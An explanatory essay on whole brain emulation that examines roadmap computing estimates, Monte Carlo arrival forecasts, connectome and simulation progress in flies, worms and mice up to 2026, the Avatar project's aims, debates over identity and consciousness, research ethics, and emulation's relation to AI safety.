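In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6, with images fine enough to resolve blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two hoped that a coarser model would do, and two thought that early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain would require at least level 4, and probably level 6 or finer. The poll covered only a small group with a strong interest in the subject. The choice of level matters because level 6 requires ten million times as much computing as level 4.

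### How much computing, and when?

Level 5 shows how the estimates work. The model divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments, small sections that each have their own voltage and ion channels. Each compartment takes about 10³ operations per time step, and a second of brain activity takes 10⁴ steps:

10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations per second.

A million dollars buys this in 2033 if the supercomputer trend holds, or in 2068 on the slower trend for commodity computers. For a billion-dollar project, Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 11.1 years from the first date and 19.1 from the second, which gives about 2022 and 2049. Itskov planned Avatar C for 2030 to 2035. The supercomputer trend fits that plan, but the commodity trend is too slow even with a billion dollars.

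The supercomputer dates also seem too early given the roadmap's own prices. According to an appendix, the fastest machine of 2008 performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second and cost $100 million, so $1 million bought only about 10¹³. Starting from that figure, the same trend reaches 10²² operations per second for $1 million in about 2041. The 2033 date fits a $100 million machine, and spending $1 billion would move the date up only to about 2030.

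These dates cover only processing power. The roadmap has no comparable timetable for scanning a human brain or for working out from the images how each part behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom said these areas were the hardest to forecast because few people worked on them and commercial demand was low. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. That somewhat supports 2045, but gives very little support to a working Avatar C ten years earlier.

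Koene gave a much lower figure in his 2012 lecture to the Moscow congress. He said that a model with 10,000 compartments per neuron would need about 1.2 exaflops, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. He added that India was paying for a 102-exaflop machine due by 2017, which could run about 100 emulations at once. That machine never appeared. The first supercomputer to pass one exaflop on the standard benchmark was Frontier, in the United States, in 2022.

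Koene's figure is roughly 8,000 times lower than the roadmap's for level 5, although both assume 10¹⁵ compartments. The most likely explanation is a missing unit of time. An appendix to the roadmap gets the same 1.2 × 10¹⁸ by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ compartments and 1,200 operations, but doesn't multiply by the number of time steps in a second. Elsewhere the roadmap gives a figure of about 1,000 operations per millisecond for each compartment. If the 1,200 operations also cover one millisecond, simulating a full second takes 1.2 × 10²¹ operations.

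That would make Koene's figure a thousand times too low and the level 5 figure about eight times too high. Koene did not show his working, and he mentioned the brain's energy use and the number of nerve impulses, so he may have reached his figure another way. With about 10²¹ operations and the appendix's prices, the million-dollar machine would become available in about 2038.

### The "50 percent by 2064" forecast

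The estimate of a 50 percent chance of emulation by 2064 comes from Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), though people sometimes credit it to the 2008 roadmap. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts how often each outcome occurs. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios.

In each run, the program picks a required level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then picks a possible path for computer prices, using curves that fit past data but eventually level off. These choices determine when the hardware is ready. Serious work on scanning starts within the next 30 years and takes about ten years, give or take ten. The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model starts at the same time, but its duration varies much more, with a standard deviation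 of 30 years. Emulation arrives when the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

The median arrival date was 2064, with half of arrivals between 2053 and 2080 and only 2.4% before 2040. Under the model, Avatar C therefore has almost no chance of arriving on time, and 2045 is well into the early tail of the distribution.

The 2064 median also covers only the runs in which emulation arrives, a condition people tend to leave out. In the other 20%, computers never became powerful enough, so only about 40% of all runs had produced an emulation by 2064. The model also assumes that the scientific problem can be solved.

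The median date also depends on the choice of computing data. An older dataset moved it to 2059, but in 51% of those runs the hardware never became good enough. A simple exponential curve, with no levelling off, moved the median to 2115 because it followed the slower long-term trend and missed the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg wrote that the model largely combined his own guesses, so the dates deserve no more confidence than those guesses. Still, Sandberg co-wrote the roadmap, and the assumptions he found reasonable gave a median almost two decades after Itskov's deadline.

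### What had happened by 2026

The deadlines for Avatar A (2020) and Avatar B (2025) have both passed. Paralysed people have controlled robot arms through brain implants, but operating a whole humanlike body by thought is still not an established technology. One reason is that sophisticated robots have more parameters to control than the interfaces can handle, as Jose Carmena, a neural engineer at Berkeley, explained at the New York congress. Avatar B is much further off, since no surgeon has put a living human brain into a robot. The missed deadlines reflect badly on the initiative's planning, but neither stage depended on emulation.

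Koene made a more relevant forecast in his review of the congress. He thought it would be feasible by 2018 to begin a project to emulate the fruit fly's brain, judging by five years of progress in mapping brains and assuming that tools for measuring function would follow in the next five. He was about right on mapping. A team published images of a whole fly brain in 2018, and researchers had turned them into a connectome by 2024. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that the map contains over 166,000 neurons.

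Tools for measuring function have lagged behind. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that air-filled tubes in the fly's brain scatter or distort light. Microscopes can film activity across the whole brain, but not reliably neuron by neuron. Koene's forecast was also easy to meet because it was only about starting a project.

Fly simulations have nevertheless attracted a lot of attention. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a model of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses controls its body. The model has no rules for changing its synapses, so the fly cannot form a memory. The 2008 roadmap defined its invertebrate milestone as an emulation "with learning", and suggested training an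 animal before the scan, then testing whether the emulation remembered the training. By that standard, Eon's fly is a simulation and has not reached the milestone.

After the male fly connectome came out, programmers linked it to video games and robots. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The simulated fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been overtrained on one track and made little use of visual input. In other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced much of the behavior.

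Mineault also explains that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. Shiu's team gave every neuron in their fly model the same properties and scaled all connections by one constant, which they found by trial and error. The model's success with feeding responses may not carry over to people, because fly brains are very similar to one another and their wiring drives much of what flies do, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex.

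Zanichelli and colleagues compared progress across five species. They count a recording or model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and no recording that distinguishes individual neurons has reached that threshold in any animal.

| Species | Recording of single neurons | Mapping at synaptic resolution | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* (300 neurons) | About 50% of neurons | About ten connectomes | Basic movement, with a simulated body |
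| Larval zebrafish (about 100,000) | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | Mostly single circuits |
| Fruit fly (about 140,000 in the brain) | Large parts of the brain, with difficulty in deep areas | Complete connectomes of both sexes' brains | Whole-brain models of feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse (about 70 million) | About 1 million neurons, or 1% | 1 mm³, or 0.2% | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
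| Human (about 100 billion) | Tiny areas, in patients | About 1 mm³, or 0.00007% | Very simplified runs at close to full scale |

There has been real progress since 2008. The effective data rate of neural recordings has risen about a hundredfold, and the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 for zebrafish. Processing power is less of an obstacle than the roadmap's tables suggest, at least for simple models. One modern graphics chip can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain made of simple neurons, but it lacks the memory to hold the model.

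The roundworm is the clearest example of why forecasts of computing power were a poor guide to when emulation would arrive. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, and simulating its 300 neurons takes little computing power, yet the models still don't reproduce its full behaviour, including learning. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of cells. Signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. A level 4 model, which has only firing neurons and synapses, would miss this. If human brains rely on such signals to a similar degree, emulation may need level 6, for which even the roadmap's optimistic supercomputer column gives 2044.

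Gizmodo reports that Eon Systems now predicts it will simulate an entire mouse connectome within two years. No such connectome exists yet, and current mapping projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. Images of the whole mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and images of a human brain would fill at least 2,000 times as much.

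## Why was emulation presented as a route to more advanced minds?

Itskov and Koene wanted emulation to improve minds as well as prolong life. In his review of the New York congress, Koene writes that Itskov called for moving personality "to an artificial carrier that will become more capable". Robohub's *Global Future 2045 takes a hard look at today* (2013) gives Itskov's aim as "a new species free from the limits of biology", and Dambrot describes the initiative's strategy as "self-directed evolution". These goals assume that a mind would be easier to improve once it ran on a machine.

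### From a copied brain to a better one

Koene (2012), in *Whole Brain Emulation Within Our Lifetime*, told the Moscow congress that experiences, and each person's characteristic responses to them, all take place in the mind, so extending life means safeguarding the mind's processes. One way is to keep the brain healthy, which also requires a healthy body and a safe environment. The other is to treat the processes like a valuable computer program. Mind Matters' *Claim* (2018) quotes his reason for thinking that awareness would survive the move to a new implementation. Most scientists, he argues, assume that the mind emerges from operations of the brain's biological machinery, so implementing the same operations again should produce it again.

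The next step is substrate independence, the idea that a mind's processes could run on other hardware, as some programs do. Ideally, engineers would rewrite those processes to suit each new machine, but nobody understands the brain well enough to do this, so Koene proposed copying the neurons instead.

The case for emulation as a route to more advanced minds relies on the 2008 roadmap's hypothesis that emulation needs no theory of how the brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom gave the example of rhythmic activity across many neurons, which may help to bind ideas together. A correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm whether or not the modellers know what it is for. But Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers would still need some theories to tell which data matter and to test the result.

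If a mind were a program, people could archive it, correct its errors and move it to better hardware. Koene called this "access". In his 2013 review, he contrasted it with living systems, which are hard to diagnose, restore or modify. Doctors cannot restore the mind of an Alzheimer's patient, for example, because the differences that matter are microscopic and specific to that brain. Carboncopies similarly says on its website that a program, unlike a brain, can improve simply by running on a better processor.

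Koene (2011) also made an evolutionary argument in *Embracing competitive developments*. He reasoned that the intelligent beings that eventually occupy most of the universe will be those that can adapt themselves to many environments. In his view, natural selection shaped human minds for the survival of genes on Earth, but people care more about the survival of their own patterns of thought, so they should want minds they can adapt. He called emulation the "most conservative" of six known routes to this goal because it only re-implements what the brain already does.

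Some of the promised benefits, such as backups and faster hardware, require very little understanding. An emulation running at 100 times the speed of a brain would do a year of thinking in less than four days. In *Everything and More*, a sceptical paper about emulation, the philosopher Mandelbaum (2022) calls human-level intelligence that works much faster than people do "weak superintelligence".

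Even an emulation's speed would have limits. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run more slowly than brains if computing power was scarce. They also calculated that computers sharing one emulation should be no more than 300 kilometres apart, the distance light travels in the millisecond that a fast nerve signal takes to cross the brain. At 1,000 times normal speed, the limit would be 300 metres.

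Redesigning a mind is much harder than speeding it up, because someone who has copied a brain without understanding it does not know what to change. Koene warned in 2011 that human intelligence may be so finely balanced that most modifications would endanger survival. He proposed experimenting gradually on emulations, changing their abilities and even what they find rewarding. This research could begin only after emulation had succeeded, and Koene did not show that it would go well.

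### What would count as success?

Sandberg and Bostrom set out success criteria for emulation. The early ones cover the scan, the list of parts and a model that produces basic brain activity, such as the rhythms of sleep. The table lists the more demanding criteria, with the promise that depends on each in the last column.

| Criterion | What the emulation must do | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
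| 4. Species-generic brain | Show the full range of human behaviour and learning | A machine with human-like intelligence |
| 5. Individual brain | Resemble one person's brain more than any other, with most of its memories and skills | Copies of particular people |
| 6a. Social role | Do a normal human job or, at the limit, convince people who knew the original | Economic use |
| 6b. Mind | Have the same kind of conscious experience as the original | A life that someone actually experiences |
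| 6c. Personal identity | Be a continuation of the original person | Immortality |

Sandberg and Bostrom were unsure how these criteria relate, or whether an emulation that met 4 and 5 would also meet the others. They set aside 6a, 6b and 6c because of the difficulties surrounding consciousness. The initiative could not do so, since Dillow and Krasnove described its goal as uploading the mind "consciousness and all", and Itskov would not gain immortality from a machine that was unconscious or was somebody else. The roadmap therefore supported the Avatar project much less than the shared vocabulary suggests.

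Some criteria are also easier to check than others. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes testing what an emulation does as a guide to how faithful it needs to be. Such tests suit criteria 4 and 5, but they cannot settle 6b directly, because a perfect imitation would say it was conscious whether or not it was. Sandberg and Bostrom still thought that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence that different materials can support the same mental states.

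### Would the copy be the same person?

In a comment on Koene's Moscow lecture, a reader named Roeland raised the most familiar objection, that uploading only copies a mind, while the original stays in its body and lives no longer than before. "So why do it?" Roeland asked. Mark Gubrud, a writer on emerging technologies, used a blog of *The New Atlantis*, a journal of technology and society, to preview a philosopher's talk called "Why Uploading Will Not Work". The philosopher told Gubrud that he himself would love to be uploaded. Gubrud called the critique devastating but said others had made essentially the same argument before.

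Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that even an exact material copy of a brain, which seems to meet every other criterion, might not meet criterion 6c. The scanning methods they considered most practical destroy the brain, so no original would be left with a competing claim to be the same person. But if a harmless scan would create a different person, it is hard to see how killing the original would change who that person is.

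Koene replied that the pattern is what matters. On this view, an emulation preserves what people value about their own survival, even if a second copy exists. Others find it easier to accept gradual replacement, in which artificial parts replace the brain bit by bit. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan and Copy* (2015), a paper on Carboncopies' *Media* page, argues that gradual replacement and copying are metaphysically equivalent. If so, anyone who accepts one should accept the other. But a sceptic who rejects copying could use the same equivalence to reject gradual replacement too.

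Sandberg and Bostrom also pointed to people who regained consciousness after a coma, or after near-drowning in cold water had temporarily stopped their brain activity. These cases suggest that identity can survive an interruption. They are weaker evidence about copying, since each patient woke up in the same brain and nobody had made a duplicate.

The objection is serious for anyone who hopes to live forever, but it hardly affects the claim about more capable minds. A copy of a good engineer could do engineering whether or not the engineer had survived.

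### Would the copy be conscious?

Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's theory ties consciousness to quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. If the theory is right, a model of neurons and synapses would leave out what matters for criterion 6b. Hameroff did not reject uploading, however, and his New York talk was titled "How Human Consciousness Could Be Uploaded Via Quantum Teleportation".

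Uploading of this kind would not work as Koene imagined. Quantum physics rules out copying an unknown quantum state, and teleportation destroys the original state while recreating it elsewhere. That would remove the puzzle about duplicates but also make backups impossible.

Sandberg and Bostrom had already replied to the quantum theory in 2008, citing estimates that the relevant quantum states last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too short to affect normal neural activity. Supporters answer that some mechanism may protect the states for longer. If the theory were true, emulation would need quantum computers. To simulate 10¹⁶ microtubules holding one quantum bit each, an ordinary computer would need 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ bits, which is physically impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it "very unlikely" that emulation would require any of this, and added that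 if cells had so much computing power inside them, it would be strange for the body to maintain a large brain that uses so much energy.

Mandelbaum, whose objection does not depend on quantum physics, compares three theories of consciousness. According to higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has another thought about it. According to global workspace theory, it is conscious when many mental processes can use it, including reasoning and speech. An emulation could meet either condition. The philosopher Ned Block defends the third, biological theory, which ties consciousness to the brain's specific electrical and chemical machinery.

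One of Block's arguments comes from an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then indicates which row to report, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw all the letters but had access to only a few, and that consciousness therefore cannot simply be availability to other mental processes. Other researchers dispute this interpretation. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

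He also objects that a connectome omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that can change how a neuron behaves. Drugs can alter a person's mood through these chemicals without changing any connections. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks a wiring diagram is enough, but a weaker one against the roadmap, because Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that modelling all such interactions was "probably crucial".

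Mandelbaum thinks that emulations without consciousness could also be useless as workers. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so emulations without feelings might have no desires and never do anything. But an emulation that meets criterion 4 shows the full range of human behaviour, including pursuing goals. If that behaviour requires feelings, an emulation without them would fail the criterion, and researchers would notice. If it does not, the emulation could work without them.

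The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, replied to Mandelbaum in a post titled *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. Hanson complains that Mandelbaum ranks emulation against other routes to superintelligence without discussing those other routes. He accepts two of the paper's main claims as true but long known, and rejects a third.

### Experiments on emulated people

If emulations are conscious, improving them by trial and error means experimenting on people. Koene said in a talk that emulations would let researchers test treatments too risky to try on real humans. When an audience member asked why emulated people should not have the same right to refuse, Koene said he did not see why they shouldn't. A writer for The New Atlantis, taking live notes on the talk, found this answer "oddly in tension" with Koene's proposal.

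Part of Koene's answer was that researchers could undo any damage. Restoring an earlier state might well repair the emulation, but someone would still have suffered before the restoration. The reply therefore addresses lasting injury but leaves open the questions of pain and consent.

In his New York talk, "Making Minds Morally: the Research Ethics of Brain Emulation", Sandberg called for good methods as well as a good future. Dambrot reports that Sandberg wanted researchers to be "ethically proactive" about the Avatar project, including questions of death and identity.

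Ethical questions would come up long before the first human emulation, because the roadmap's earlier milestones include emulations of insects or snails, then mice or rats, and then larger mammals. Sandberg and Bostrom thought people might come to worry about the welfare of emulated animals as they do about real ones. A human emulation would also need a reasonable body and surroundings, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within days. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting that Sandberg co-chaired, also lists failed uploads, breaches of privacy and the mistreatment of conscious emulations as concerns.

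### Emulation and artificial intelligence

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told the New York congress that there was no theoretical objection to copying a human mind onto another platform. Koene's account of the talk adds that copying a mind is not the same as fully understanding it or advancing AI. The distinction supports the idea that copying a brain requires little understanding of it. But it weakens the idea that copying leads to better minds, because researchers could have a working emulation and still not know how to design anything more intelligent.

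For Sandberg and Bostrom in 2008, emulation's appeal was its well-defined goal. They wrote that there was no clear metric of how far AI was from success, whereas emulation researchers could work through a series of animals. Koene went further in 2011, suggesting that truly general superintelligent AI might be impossible. He argued that a mind with no fixed drives could conclude that nothing mattered and become passive or destroy itself. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treated emulation as one of several paths to machine superintelligence.

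Emulation also attracted people who worried about AI safety. The Foresight report explains the hope that emulations would share human values because they came from human brains. That is some reassurance, but humans can be dangerous too, and speeding up, copying and modifying an emulation might change its values.

Others feared that emulation research would make AI more dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers must partly understand the brain before they can emulate it. If that partial understanding is powerful, AI developers will probably use it, and if it is not, emulation is still far away. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's book, also discusses whether emulation would be good. The worry is weaker if researchers can copy a brain without learning how it thinks,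 because their work should then give AI developers little to use.

About thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire for the 2023 workshop to consider whether emulation could arrive in time to help. Sandberg's talk was titled "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?" According to the Foresight report, the strategy would work only if advanced AI was not extremely close, if a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and if doing so did not create other serious risks.

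Participants disagreed widely about timing. Robert McIntyre, of the brain preservation company Nectome, discussed the possibility of uploading a human brain within five years. He thought a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Hanson thought the age of emulations could begin in the next century. One working group expected to need 50 years for a complete brain model that included cells other than neurons. Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI alignment, had cut her own estimate for the arrival of dangerous AI from ten years to five. The workshop awarded its three winning projects $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, which was far too little to speed up the field by itself.

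In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) presented emulation as a fallback for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. Koene argued that if developers had not reached AGI by the time a computing cluster cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, further scaling would probably not be worth the money. They might then need new ideas from the brain, which emulation research could supply.

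The case for this insurance has since weakened. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that some credible forecasters, including leaders of major AI laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years. By late 2026, machine learning systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Nobody had produced a validated emulation of even a worm's brain.

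Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher at the 2023 workshop, argued that emulations would make economic sense as workers only if they cost no more than AGI. They now look very unlikely to reach that point before AGI arrives. The other motive he identified was personal survival, for which no AI system can replace emulation.
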